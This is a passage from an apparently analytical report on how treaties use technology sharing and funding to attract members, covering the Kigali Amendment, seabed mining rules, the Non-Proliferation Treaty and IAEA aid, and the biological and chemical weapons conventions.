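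In October 2016, after seven years of talks, members meeting in Rwanda adopted the Kigali Amendment, which requires them to cut HFCs by 80% to 85% over the following decades. Most developing countries had to begin limiting HFCs in 2024, while a second group, including India, Pakistan and several Gulf states, has until 2028. India ratified the amendment in September 2021.

By October 2026, 175 of the protocol's 198 members had ratified the amendment, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026). The Fund had approved first-stage plans for 91 countries, worth $174.5 million in total. World production and use of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024.

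Kigali makes it slightly easier to separate the possible reasons for joining, because its ban on trade in HFCs with non-members does not start until 2033. Many states have therefore ratified before facing any penalty, although they know that one is coming. More immediate reasons to ratify are the prospect of grants and, for some countries, a later start to their obligations. These governments also already belonged to a treaty that had worked, and they had ozone offices that the Fund helped to pay for.

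Patents are again drawing complaints. Down To Earth's *A monopoly like none other* counts 107 patents that foreign companies have filed in India on hydrofluoroolefins, the next generation of refrigerants, and argues that no Indian company could make or sell these refrigerants without a licence. The filings peaked between 2008 and 2010, as governments began to discuss limits on HFCs. A company that expects a treaty to create a market has a reason to patent early, so negotiations can make the technology harder to share.

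Donors have also become less generous. *Countries Agree on a Nearly Billion-Dollar HFC Phasedown Fund* (Kaur, 2023) reported that members agreed in 2023 on a record $965 million for 2024 to 2026. For 2027 to 2029, the technology panel estimated a need of between $1.230 billion and $1.692 billion, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). In Kigali on 7 November 2026, members settled on $695 million. Only $360 million of it is new money, and the other $335 million is left over from earlier years.

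The total is 28% lower than in the previous period and little more than half of the panel's lowest estimate. The Ozone Secretariat calls it adequate, but many delegates said it did not match the growing needs of the next three years, according to EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026). The large unspent balance suggests that slow spending is part of the problem, so the fund may not need as much money.

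Almost every state has already joined, so the smaller sum is more a test of compliance than of membership. India and the other late starters face their first HFC limits in 2028, within the new funding period. If the money is inadequate, they can use the clause from London to argue that the donors' failure has left them unable to comply, which gives recipients some leverage over donors.

### Compulsory transfer on the seabed

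The seabed regime shows how states that own a technology respond when a treaty obliges them to share it, although it does not govern a catastrophic risk. Mining might damage life in the deep ocean, but states did not negotiate the rules to prevent harm on a continental or global scale.

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, adopted in 1982, covers navigation, fishing, coastal waters and much else. One part deals with the seabed beyond any country's control, where lumps of rock called nodules contain nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese. The convention declared these minerals "the common heritage of mankind". It created an International Seabed Authority to manage them and a mining company, the Enterprise, that the Authority would own.

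A company that wanted to mine had to propose an area large enough for two mines, and the Authority would reserve half for the Enterprise or for developing countries. Since the Enterprise had no equipment or experience, Article 5 of Annex III of the convention required private miners to provide the technology.

If the Enterprise could not buy equally good technology on the open market on fair commercial terms, a mining company had to license its own technology to the Enterprise on such terms. If the company used a nodule collector designed by a separate engineering firm, it could not use the collector without that firm's written promise to license it to the Enterprise under the same conditions. Developing countries that mined a reserved area could claim the same help, and the duty would last until ten years after the Enterprise began commercial production.

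The Enterprise would have paid for the technology, but companies would still have had to equip a competitor, and their governments would have had to help finance that competitor's first mine. In July 1982, President Reagan announced that the United States would not sign, listing the mandatory transfer of private technology among his objections. Britain and West Germany did not sign either. France, Italy and Japan signed but did not ratify.

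Developing countries went ahead and joined the convention. By November 1993, it had the 60 ratifications it needed to enter into force a year later, but Iceland was the only Western industrial state that had ratified it. The Authority was about to begin work without most of the countries that had the money and technology for seabed mining.

### What changed in 1994

Governments had been looking for a compromise since 1990, and in July 1994 the UN General Assembly adopted an agreement that rewrote the seabed rules. It states that Article 5 "shall not apply", so mining companies do not have to hand over their designs. The Enterprise and developing countries must now look for technology on the open market or through joint ventures. If they fail, the Authority may ask mining companies and their governments to help them get it on fair commercial terms, with protection for intellectual property.

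After holding out for twelve years, industrial states began joining as soon as the terms changed. Australia and Germany joined in October 1994, Italy in January 1995, France and Japan in 1996, and Britain in 1997. The convention now has about 170 members.

The new agreement did more than remove Article 5. Governments no longer had to finance the Enterprise's first mine, and the Enterprise had to begin through joint ventures. The agreement dropped production limits that would have protected mines on land, and it dropped a yearly fee of $1 million on each mining contract before production began. It let groups of states, including major investors and consumers, block decisions in the Authority's council, and reserved a seat there for the United States if it joined. It also ended a procedure that could have changed the mining rules for a state without its consent. Reagan had also objected to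 several of the terms it changed, so the wave of ratifications can't show how much technology transfer mattered by itself.

Metal prices had also been lower than hoped in the 1970s, and by the early 1990s few companies expected seabed mining to become profitable for many years. That made the technology less valuable to those who wanted it and compromise easier for both sides. But prices had been weak through much of the 1980s, and the industrial states had still not joined. Low prices help explain why developing countries were willing to give up Article 5, but they explain less well why the industrial states ratified so soon afterwards.

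Most of the convention had nothing to do with mining. Industrial states wanted its secure rules on navigation and coastal waters, but the seabed provisions deterred them from joining. Removing an unwelcome duty can bring states into a treaty they otherwise like, but it gives them no reason to join one that offers them little.

The United States, whose objections did most to shape the new terms, has still not joined the convention despite its other attractions. It signed the 1994 agreement, but the Senate has never approved membership. In April 2025, President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for seabed mining under American law, including in areas beyond national jurisdiction.

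The London meeting on ozone offered money from public budgets to countries that were free to refuse it, and left patents with the companies that owned them. China and India, the main recipients at stake, joined. By contrast, the 1982 seabed rules required private companies to help a rival, and the governments of those companies stayed out until that requirement was removed. India had wanted a similar requirement in the ozone treaty, which might well have driven away the states that were supposed to pay.

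Donors also had a better reason to be generous over ozone. People in America and Europe would be safer if China stopped making CFCs, whereas teaching the Enterprise to mine nodules would give American and European companies a new competitor. Some of the difference between the two treaties may therefore come from what providers got in return, rather than from whether the sharing was voluntary.

### The Moon and the high seas

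The Moon Agreement of 1979 applied the idea of common heritage to the Moon and other bodies in the solar system. It contains no duty to transfer technology like the one for seabed mining. Its members commit to setting up rules for mining when it is about to become feasible. Those rules must include an "equitable sharing" of the benefits, with special attention to developing countries and to the countries that contributed to exploration.

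Only 17 states belong to the Moon Agreement. China, Russia and the United States, the countries that have launched people into space on their own rockets, have never joined, and Saudi Arabia withdrew in 2024. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which does not promise to share income from resources, has more than 110 members. An unspecified future obligation may be as strong a deterrent as a precise one to the states that expect to pay. But the Moon Agreement also offered little that the earlier treaty did not already provide. The promised share of income was a weak inducement even for developing countries, the intended beneficiaries, because that income may never exist, and most of them have not joined either.

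Governments took a more cautious approach to marine life in international waters, where companies and laboratories collect organisms whose genes may be useful in medicines or industrial products. The high seas biodiversity agreement, adopted in 2023, requires members to share samples and genetic data, and to cooperate in providing training and marine technology on mutually agreed terms. On top of their contributions to the agreement's budget, developed members pay half that amount into a special fund.

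The agreement reached the required 60 ratifications in September 2025 and entered into force on 17 January 2026 with about 80 members. These include France and the European Union, so states with advanced marine research have accepted these terms, whereas most space powers have not accepted those of the Moon Agreement. The United States has signed but not ratified. The agreement also creates protected areas at sea, which many of these governments wanted anyway, so they may have tolerated its benefit-sharing terms more than they were attracted by them.

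Members may later add payments linked to product sales, but any state can then delay applying the new terms to itself for up to four years. A government deciding whether to ratify therefore knows what it will owe at first and has some protection if that amount rises.

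## Nuclear treaties and the promise of peaceful technology

Donors under the Montreal Protocol paid for technology that replaced ozone-depleting chemicals. Nuclear technology is harder to share safely because much of it is dual-use. A reactor that makes isotopes for hospitals also makes plutonium, and a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can enrich it further for bombs. Sharing this technology might persuade a government to forgo nuclear weapons, but it might also make them easier to build.

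### Three offers

In June 1946, when only the United States had the atomic bomb, Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission. An international authority would own or manage every nuclear activity that could lead to a weapon, from uranium mines to enrichment plants. It would also do research, license safer work such as medical uses, and share the peaceful benefits among countries. The United States would give up its bombs, but only once the controls were working. No country could veto the punishment of a violator.

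Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order: governments would ban and destroy the weapons before setting up controls. The Baruch Plan would have left the United States as the only country with bombs during the transition, and it would have opened Soviet territory to inspectors from a body in which America and its friends had a majority. In December 1946 ten members of the commission voted for the plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan needed Soviet consent, which never came, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

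The promise of shared knowledge did not win over the Soviet Union, the state whose consent mattered most. Soviet scientists, helped by spies, were already learning how to build reactors and bombs, so the offer was worth less to Moscow than to most other governments. But the plan also demanded so much that its failure is weak evidence about what shared technology could achieve on easier terms.

President Eisenhower asked for much less in his "Atoms for Peace" speech of December 1953. He proposed that governments donate nuclear material to an international agency, which would put it to use in electricity, medicine and farming. Recipients had to promise not to use the help for military purposes, but they did not have to renounce nuclear weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which some proposals for governing AI take as a model, began work in Vienna in 1957. Its stock of donated material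 stayed small because suppliers preferred to deal with recipients directly. Suppliers were not always careful, and Hymans (2011) notes in *Proliferation Implications of Civil Nuclear Cooperation* that they exported sizeable quantities of weapons-grade uranium as fuel for research reactors.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 tied peaceful technology to a promise not to acquire nuclear weapons at all. It recognises as nuclear-weapon states the five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. All other members must forgo nuclear weapons and accept safeguards, the inspections and accounting that the Agency uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use.

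The first American and Soviet drafts of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in 1965, dealt mainly with weapons. The two governments added an article on peaceful uses in 1967, and Mexico and other states without nuclear weapons pressed them to strengthen it. The final version, Article IV, gives every member a right to take part in the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful purposes. Members that can help must contribute to the further development of peaceful uses, with attention to the needs of developing countries.

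| Offer | What other states would get | What they would give up |
|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Peaceful benefits through an international authority | All dangerous nuclear work of their own |
| Atoms for Peace, 1953 | Reactors, fuel and training | Military use of the help they received |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | A right to the "fullest possible exchange" | Nuclear weapons |

Unlike the terms agreed in London for the ozone treaty, Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty creates no fund and specifies no amount of money, so it is hard for one member to prove that another has violated it.

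People also disagree about whether technology was the main benefit offered. In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, Brown and Kaplow (2014) describe nuclear assistance in exchange for not seeking weapons as part of the regime's central bargain. In *The Bomb Wins Again*, Rauf (2026), a former head of verification policy at the Agency, instead treats the five weapon states' promise of disarmament in Article VI as central. If he is right, many governments may have regarded peaceful technology as a welcome extra.

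### Why states joined

More than 40 states had ratified the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty when it entered into force in March 1970. Two IAEA officials, Paulo Barretto and Ana María Cetto, wrote in the IAEA Bulletin (2005) that the treaty had 178 members by its 1995 review conference and that a later campaign brought it close to universal membership. It now has 191 members. Barretto and Cetto describe the treaty as a system of "rewards and benefits" for states that forgo nuclear weapons, but the membership figures alone cannot show that states joined because of the rewards.

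Most members had little to give up. The political scientist Nicholas Miller counts a little more than 15 countries that have pursued nuclear weapons since the first power reactor started up in 1954, according to Dartmouth College's summary of his work, *Nuclear energy programs do not increase likelihood of proliferation, study finds* (2017). A government with no weapons programme and no plans for one sacrificed almost nothing by joining, and it gained if its neighbours joined too, since it then had less reason to fear their reactors. A small benefit could have been enough to persuade such a government, but it might also have joined without one if asked.

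The states that joined last had more at stake. South Africa, which had secretly built six bombs and then dismantled them, joined in 1991. Argentina joined in 1995 and Brazil in 1998, after the two had ended their long nuclear rivalry. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. In *Leaders and Laggards* (2004), Christopher Way and Karthika Sasikumar compared how quickly countries joined and linked slow joining to the security motives that make a bomb attractive. Article IV offered all these states the same right from the start, so it can't explain why Argentina waited 25 years and then joined.

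Security guarantees better explain the choices of some of the countries most able to build weapons. West Germany, Italy and Japan all had advanced industries and American protection. Rauf, who is sceptical of the argument, reports that NATO governments maintain that Germany, Belgium and the Netherlands have no bombs of their own precisely because of the American guarantee. Peaceful technology also mattered to West Germany, Italy and Japan. They feared that inspections would expose their commercial secrets and hold back their nuclear industries, while competitors in the weapon states faced no compulsory inspections. West Germany and Italy ratified only in 1975, and Japan in 1976, after they had settled how the inspections would work. For these states, Article IV protected industries they already had. It removed a reason to stay out, much as the 1994 agreement on seabed mining did.

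Great-power pressure overlaps with both explanations. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, argue that the treaty rested on collusion between the United States and the Soviet Union, which both stood to lose if more countries acquired nuclear weapons. Rebecca Davis Gibbons (2022), in *The Hegemon's Tool Kit*, gives most weight to American effort. In her account, countries with close ties to the United States joined with little persuasion, while those without such ties needed much more. Cuba, for example, joined only in 2002. Pressure is hard to separate from benefit sharing because the superpowers were also the main suppliers of reactors and fuel, and could pressure customers by threatening to cut off their fuel.

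Two cases on the Korean peninsula come closest to the pattern of a state that stayed out, received an offer, and then joined. South Korea signed the treaty in 1968 but did not ratify it. In the early 1970s it began secret work towards a bomb while also trying to buy a Canadian power reactor. Canada insisted on ratification before the sale, the United States pressed for it too, and South Korea ratified in April 1975. The reactor helped to secure ratification, but South Korea kept trying to buy a French plant that could extract plutonium. It gave up that purchase in 1976, only after the United States had put in question both nuclear cooperation and the wider alliance that protected South Korea.

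North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in December 1985 because the Soviet Union had made membership a condition for supplying power reactors, but the reactors never arrived. North Korea delayed its safeguards agreement until 1992, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The offer brought in the kind of state the treaty most needed, but it did not reduce the danger. It is impossible to know whether North Korea would have complied if the Soviet Union had supplied the reactors.

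In both cases the inducement was a power reactor from a particular supplier, worth far more than the Agency's help. The Agency's technical cooperation programme provides equipment, experts, training and fellowships. Ford (2018), an American official, lists some of its results in the speech *Nuclear Technical Cooperation*: rice yields in Panama rose by half, Senegal got rid of the tsetse fly, and Honduras opened its first public clinic for a type of radiation treatment for cancer. These projects can do a great deal of good for their cost. But in 2007 the programme spent about $93 million on 122 countries and territories, or roughly $760,000 each, an amount unlikely to decide whether a government renounces nuclear weapons.

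Contributions are voluntary, and donors have not always paid even these sums. In 1992, contributions reached only 65% of the target, according to Barretto and Cetto. If technical cooperation had been the main reason states belonged to the treaty, some members would probably have left, or at least threatened to, when the money fell short.

In 1995, members extended the treaty permanently, beyond its initial 25-year term. Rauf regards a resolution on a Middle East free of nuclear weapons as an essential part of the package that persuaded Arab states to agree. Those states wanted Israel to join the treaty and open its facilities to inspection, and technical help could not substitute for that.

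Ford argues that the treaty also encourages suppliers to share nuclear technology, because inspections and export rules give them some confidence that recipients will not misuse it. On this view, access to technology is as much a result of the treaty's success as a reward for joining. States therefore have a collective reason to keep the treaty strong, but a small country could free-ride, since its absence would hardly reduce suppliers' confidence in everyone else.

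### Agency help for states outside the treaty

Article IV promises technology to treaty members, but the Agency also helps states outside the treaty. The Agency is eleven years older than the treaty, and India, Israel and Pakistan belonged to it before the treaty entered into force. Its statute does not require states to join the treaty to receive help. Barretto and Cetto write that the Agency judges projects by their technical merit, the recipient government's priorities and the likely benefit to the country. Donors that paid for extra projects used to favour treaty members, but that preference faded as nearly every state joined the treaty.

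*Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2009), a report by the US Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), puts the help given to the three non-members from 1997 to 2007 at $24.6 million. Pakistan received $17.3 million, Israel $3.9 million and India $3.4 million. India took part only in regional projects, whereas Israel and Pakistan had 63 national projects between them, in areas such as pest control, nuclear medicine and reactor safety. In 2007 Pakistan received $2.2 million, almost three times the average for all recipients. Ford's list of successes made possible by the non-proliferation regime even includes a food-testing laboratory in Pakistan.

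Treaty members could also receive help while neglecting their duties. In 2007, 13 members received about $4 million even though they had not brought the required safeguards agreement into force. Most were more than ten years past the deadline. The United States asks the Agency to consider a country's treaty membership and safeguards when spending American contributions, but GAO found that the Agency did not.

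Boureston and Lacey, in *Nuclear Technical Cooperation*, argue that this policy greatly weakens the incentive to join the treaty and comply with it. They recommend making membership a condition for help, much as the chemical weapons treaty limits some trade with non-members. Their argument is sound, but it has limits. Pakistan's share came to about $1.6 million a year, and a government that built its bomb out of fear of India would not have given up the bomb to keep that money. Cutting off the help would also have harmed other countries, which are safer if Pakistan runs its reactors well.

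Withdrawing help from a member that breaks the rules has had little visible effect either. The Agency's board found in September 2005 that Iran had violated its safeguards obligations. In November 2006 it refused help for a reactor at Arak, because that type of reactor could also produce enough plutonium for one or two bombs a year. After the UN Security Council imposed sanctions that December, the Agency stopped or restricted 22 of its 55 projects involving Iran. Iranian officials said this would not halt their nuclear work, and the work continued. Iran had received $15.6 million in help over eleven years, which was very little compared with the cost of its own programme.

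The board's decision nevertheless alarmed other recipients, and countries including Cuba, Indonesia, Sudan, Syria and Venezuela complained of political interference in technical aid. Attaching conditions to a benefit can therefore make it less attractive to states that comply, if they suspect powerful members will one day apply the conditions unfairly.

### The exemption for India

Exporters of reactors and fuel had more to withhold than the Agency did. In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporters responded by forming what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. In 1992 its members agreed to make no new sales of reactors or fuel to states other than the five weapon powers unless the buyers accepted safeguards on all their nuclear activities. Treaty members without weapons already had to accept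 such safeguards, so the trade became close to a club good.

India stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty anyway. It saw China and Pakistan as threats, and it could join only by giving up its weapons, because the treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states only those that tested before 1967. India tested more weapons in 1998. Thirty-four years of restrictions kept uranium scarce and made its nuclear power programme slower and more expensive, but did not persuade it to join.

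In September 2008 the suppliers' group, under strong American pressure, exempted India from the rule. India agreed to separate its civil facilities from its military ones, accept inspections of the civil ones, and continue its halt to nuclear testing. It later placed 14 of its 22 reactors under safeguards and kept the rest, along with its weapons, outside them. The exemption allowed India to buy uranium and reactors abroad much as treaty members could.

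Supporters of the exemption argued that partial inspection was better than none, since India was not going to join the treaty. Critics replied that states which had given up weapons to join now received little that India did not, and that other governments would learn from India's example. Pakistan soon asked for the same treatment, and China later built more reactors there despite the suppliers' rule. But no member left the treaty because of the exemption. This suggests that most members stayed for reasons other than access to nuclear trade, although a few governments may have concluded that a large enough country can wait for better terms.

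The case also shows a weakness in threats of exclusion, one that appeared in the simulated offer to bring the United States back to the Kyoto Protocol. The outsider's partners may value its business or friendship more than the rule. The United States wanted a strategic partner in Asia, and several exporters wanted customers. A small, poor non-member could not have expected an exemption on the same terms.

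### Whether sharing made weapons more likely

Suppliers shared a great deal of peaceful nuclear technology, even if it attracted few states to the treaty. Researchers disagree about whether this sharing raised or lowered the risk of proliferation.

Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, assembled more than 2,000 civil nuclear cooperation agreements signed by pairs of countries between 1950 and 2000, and combined statistical tests with country case studies. States that received civil help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to end up with a bomb, especially when they also faced a security threat. The pattern extended beyond obviously dangerous equipment to the training of scientists and the supply of research or power reactors, and Fuhrmann urges suppliers to reconsider such help.

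Brown and Kaplow studied the Agency's own projects since 1972, which earlier research on nuclear assistance had left out. They expected some of these projects to make a weapons programme cheaper and therefore more likely. They found a link between weapons programmes and projects related to the nuclear fuel cycle, which runs from mining uranium to making fuel and dealing with it after use. This finding is narrower than Fuhrmann's and easier to act on, because suppliers could restrict fuel-cycle projects and still pay for cancer clinics and crop research.

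Restricting projects requires knowing what each one involves. American laboratories reviewed 1,565 project proposals from 1998 to 2006 for possible military uses, but according to GAO they received only the title for 97% of the proposals. Iran's request for help with the Arak reactor was titled "Strengthening Safety Capabilities for the Construction of a Research Reactor". The reviewers saw some risk in 43 proposals, and the Agency approved 34 of those. Its safeguards staff have run their own checks since 2004 but keep the results confidential. The State Department told GAO that no project in Cuba, Iran, Sudan or Syria had been shown to have helped a weapons programme. GAO replied that nobody had enough information to be confident of that.

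Both statistical studies face the problem that governments may seek civil help because they already want a bomb. Suppose 15 of 100 states want one because of a dangerous neighbour. Ten of those 15 ask for civil help, partly as cover, and so do 40 of the 85 states that don't want one. Of the 50 states that get help, ten (20%) try to build a bomb. Of the 50 that get none, five (10%) do. Help seems to double the risk, although in this example it has no effect. Researchers can adjust for threats they can measure, such as a history of military disputes, but not for intentions that a government keeps secret.

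Hymans doubts the common assumption that countries absorb all the nuclear assistance they are given. Much of nuclear engineering depends on practical experience that suppliers often do not or cannot pass on. A weapons programme also needs scientists who will spend years on secret work, and foreign contacts give them the option of moving abroad for a better career or staying and arguing with their superiors.

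Hymans tests this on Yugoslavia, whose leader, Josip Broz Tito, had nuclear ambitions soon after the Second World War. The United States, the Soviet Union and European countries all gave the Yugoslav programme generous help when controls were minimal. If such help reliably leads to a bomb, it should have done so there. He argues that the scientists' foreign ties made them less loyal to the regime's plans and hastened the programme's collapse.

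Yugoslavia shows that a country can receive generous nuclear help without building a bomb, but one case can't show how often this happens. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan did the reverse of what Hymans describes. He worked in the Dutch enrichment industry in the early 1970s and took its designs home, where they became the basis of Pakistan's uranium bomb. Hymans accepts that civil cooperation advanced some countries' weapons programmes and argues only that it held others back.

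Some statistical work supports him. He reports that Philipp Bleek's models (2010) did not confirm Fuhrmann's result, and that a few of them linked civil nuclear help with a lower chance of acquiring weapons. Bleek did not believe that help could have had this effect and suspected that his models had left out another factor. Alexander Montgomery found a similar pattern and was more willing to accept it.

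Miller examined energy programmes instead of assistance, from 1954 to 2000. Of the 15 or more countries that sought weapons, only five did so after starting an energy programme: Argentina, Brazil, India, Iran and Pakistan. The others had begun seeking weapons before starting one or sought them more secretly. Countries that pursued weapons alongside an energy programme were not significantly more likely to succeed than those without one.

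Miller accepts that an energy programme makes a country more technically able to build nuclear weapons, but he thinks political obstacles offset this. Plans for a power station attract the attention of foreign intelligence agencies, and buying from foreign companies makes suspicious activity easier for those agencies to notice. A country that depends on a few suppliers for fuel and parts also has more to lose from sanctions. In this account, civil technology restrains a state after the state has received it, because other countries can cut off its supplies.

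The count of five out of 15 is weak evidence that energy programmes don't lead countries to seek weapons, because most countries have never had one. Roughly 30 countries had built power reactors by 2000 and about 160 had not. If five of the 30 sought weapons and ten of the 160 did, the countries with reactors were more than twice as likely to try. But that comparison overstates the effect of reactors, because countries that can afford them are also richer and better able to build bombs. The count is therefore of little use without the wider statistical comparison, and Miller's explanation of why suppliers have leverage is at least as valuable.

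The researchers disagree partly because they measured different things. Fuhrmann counted agreements of many kinds, Brown and Kaplow looked at Agency projects, and Miller looked at programmes to generate electricity. Their results can all be partly right, because a country can learn a lot from research reactors and foreign training without building a power station. India's bomb material, for example, came from a research reactor. Also, only 15 or so countries sought weapons, so a result can change if researchers judge differently when one or two of them began.

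The treaty's effect is separate from the effect of civil nuclear help, because a state could receive help without joining or join without receiving much help. In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?*, Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu (2016) tried to correct for the fact that states with no interest in the bomb are the most willing to join. They used countries' records on other treaties to estimate how likely each was to make such commitments, then compared members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty with similar non-members. Members were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann thus has evidence that civil help raises the danger of proliferation and that the treaty reduces it.

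The evidence is strongest against sharing fuel-cycle technology with a state that has a serious enemy. Iraq and North Korea both ran secret weapons programmes while they belonged to the treaty, so membership was not a sufficient safeguard. The route from radiotherapy or pest control to a weapon is much longer. Fuhrmann's finding about training may also partly reflect the ambitions of the governments that sought it. Suppliers can lower the risk by providing fuel without the means to make it, but recipients may then want their own enrichment plants to avoid depending on suppliers, as Iran did.

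### The 2026 review conference

Members review the treaty about every five years. They met in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026 and, for the third time in a row, failed to agree on a final document. The main obstacle was disagreement over Iran. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Iran refused, and it objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, decided not to put the text forward for adoption.

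Peaceful uses were much less contentious in principle. Members expressed general support for sharing nuclear technology under safeguards, and the last draft kept a section on the subject, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). A working paper published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs on behalf of a group of states called the treaty the basis for cooperation on peaceful uses. Developing countries in the Non-Aligned group had already called for the fullest possible exchange under Article IV at a preparatory meeting in August 2024, according to a United Nations record.

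Members disagreed about what that right protects. The American delegate accused Iran of enriching uranium to levels with no civilian purpose while denying inspectors access. Iran's delegate accused two nuclear-armed states of attacking a country that had no nuclear weapons. Israel and the United States had bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and further strikes followed between February and April 2026. These sites were under safeguards, and Rauf writes that after the attacks the Agency could no longer continuously track Iran's nuclear material. He reports that most non-Western members supported Iran's view that the strikes violated the treaty, and that the United States and its allies kept any mention of the strikes out of the draft.

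The dispute affects the value of the original offer, under which a government accepts inspections and expects to be able to use its nuclear plants in return. If other states may bomb those plants when they distrust its intentions, the right in Article IV is worth less, especially to a country with powerful enemies. The treaty also becomes less valuable to a member's neighbours if that member can come close to a bomb while claiming the right. Six months after the conference, Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, still listed peaceful uses, disarmament and non-proliferation among the subjects that divide the members.

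## Biological and chemical weapons conventions compared

The Non-Proliferation Treaty's promise of the "fullest possible exchange" of peaceful technology reappears in much the same form in the later biological and chemical weapons conventions. But only the chemical weapons convention has an inspection agency and limits trade with states that have not joined. If those extra terms affect whether states join, the two conventions' memberships should have grown differently.

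### Two similar promises

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. According to *BWC Article X* (Shearer, Vahey and colleagues, 2025), Soviet-bloc states proposed the convention's language on peaceful cooperation in 1971, largely copying the nuclear treaty. The resulting Article X gives members the same right to exchange equipment, materials and information, but for peaceful biology. Members that can help must contribute to disease prevention and other peaceful uses. Governments must also avoid hampering members' economic or technological development when they carry out the treaty.

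Shearer and colleagues describe Article X as an added benefit to attract states that had never considered biological weapons. It was probably a weak incentive, because it creates no fund, and states outside the treaty could still read published research and get help against disease from the World Health Organization. The negotiators were mainly concerned with disarmament, and Article X became a major issue only in later decades, as developing countries in the Non-Aligned Movement pressed for more help. Article X is therefore unlikely to explain why most early members joined.

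The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 contains similar promises in its Article XI and goes further on trade. Members must not keep restrictions on chemical trade with one another that are incompatible with the treaty, and they must review their trade rules for such restrictions.

The chemical treaty also has an agency, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, with about 500 staff. It inspects weapons sites and chemical plants, trains chemists and helps governments write the laws the treaty requires. Any member that doubts another's compliance can request an inspection anywhere on that state's territory. A member attacked or threatened with chemical weapons can ask for protective equipment and medical help. The biological treaty also obliges members to help a victim, but it has no agency to organise that help.

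Only the chemical treaty limits trade with non-members. It sorts dangerous chemicals into three lists:

- Members may not supply non-members with anything on the first list, which includes nerve agents such as sarin.
- Since April 2000 they may not trade chemicals on the second list with non-members either. One of these is thiodiglycol, which manufacturers use in inks and dyes but which can also be turned into mustard gas.
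- Chemicals on the third list have large industrial uses. Members may still export them to a non-member if its government certifies that the use is peaceful.

### How membership grew

The biological treaty entered into force in March 1975 and the chemical treaty in April 1997. Their approximate membership since then is as follows:

| End of year | Biological treaty | Chemical treaty |
|---|---|---|
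| 1997 | 140 | 105 |
| 2001 | 144 | 145 |
| 2006 | 155 | 181 |
| 2016 | 178 | 192 |
| 2025 | 189 | 193 |

The biological treaty had a 22-year head start, but the chemical treaty caught up in membership within five years. Timing explains part of this. About 130 states signed the chemical treaty within days of its opening in January 1993, soon after the Cold War ended, and many were still completing ratification in the late 1990s. The years from 2001 to 2006 allow a fairer comparison, because both treaties were open to the same governments in the same political conditions. In that time, the chemical treaty gained about 36 members and the biological treaty about 11. The promise of peaceful exchange can't explain this gap, because both treaties made much the same promise.

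The Chemical Weapons Convention's limits on trade with non-members probably influenced states with large chemical industries. American chemical companies urged the Senate to approve the treaty, warning that they could lose hundreds of millions of dollars a year in sales if the United States stayed out. The Senate approved it a few days before it entered into force.

Trade limits are less likely to explain why Kiribati, a small Pacific state with hardly any chemical industry, joined the chemical treaty in 2000 but the biological treaty only in May 2025. Comoros joined the chemical treaty in 2006 and the biological treaty in February 2025. Eight states were still outside the biological treaty in August 2025, according to Richard Guthrie's *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2025). Six of them, including Chad, Haiti and Somalia, already belonged to the chemical treaty.

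Many of these governments probably had no objection to the biological treaty but had more urgent business. The OPCW could send people to persuade them and help with the legal work, and in 2003 its members adopted a plan to recruit the remaining states. The biological treaty had no permanent staff of its own until 2006, and now has four. Help with legislation is also a shared benefit, but it makes joining easier without giving a state much reason to want to join.

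The comparison suggests that a general promise of exchange attracts members slowly when little else supports it. It can't show how much trade limits, inspection and recruitment each added, because the chemical treaty had all three when it grew fastest.

None of them won over the most important holdouts either. Egypt has refused to join the chemical treaty as long as Israel stays outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Israel has signed the chemical treaty but not ratified it. North Korea belongs to the biological treaty, which has no inspectors, but not to the chemical treaty, which has them. Syria joined the chemical treaty in 2013 under threat of American air strikes, and its government then used chemical weapons while a member.

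Inspection may deter some states from joining, but it makes membership better evidence of compliance. OPCW inspectors have verified the destruction of all the chemical weapons that members declared, about 72,000 tonnes, the last of them in 2023. The biological treaty has no comparable inspections, and the Soviet Union, which helped to write it, secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history while a member. Membership totals, now 189 for the biological treaty and 193 for the chemical one, do not reflect this difference.

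### The quarrel over export controls

Iraq made chemical weapons in the 1980s with materials and equipment from foreign companies, many of them Western. Exporting countries responded in 1985 by forming the Australia Group, which coordinates export licences. The group now has more than 40 members and also covers biological equipment and materials. A member government may refuse to let a company sell a fermenter to another country, even if that country has joined both weapons treaties.

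Many developing countries regard such refusals, along with economic sanctions, as a breach of Articles X and XI. In a March 2026 statement to the OPCW's governing council, the Non-Aligned Movement (2026) and China called for the removal of discriminatory restrictions, which they said were contrary to the "letter and spirit" of the chemical treaty. They also said that states outside the treaty should get no benefit from it. They want peaceful chemistry to be what economists call a club good, available to every treaty member. The Australia Group's controls give members unequal access, since a country can join the treaty, accept inspections and still be refused a licence.

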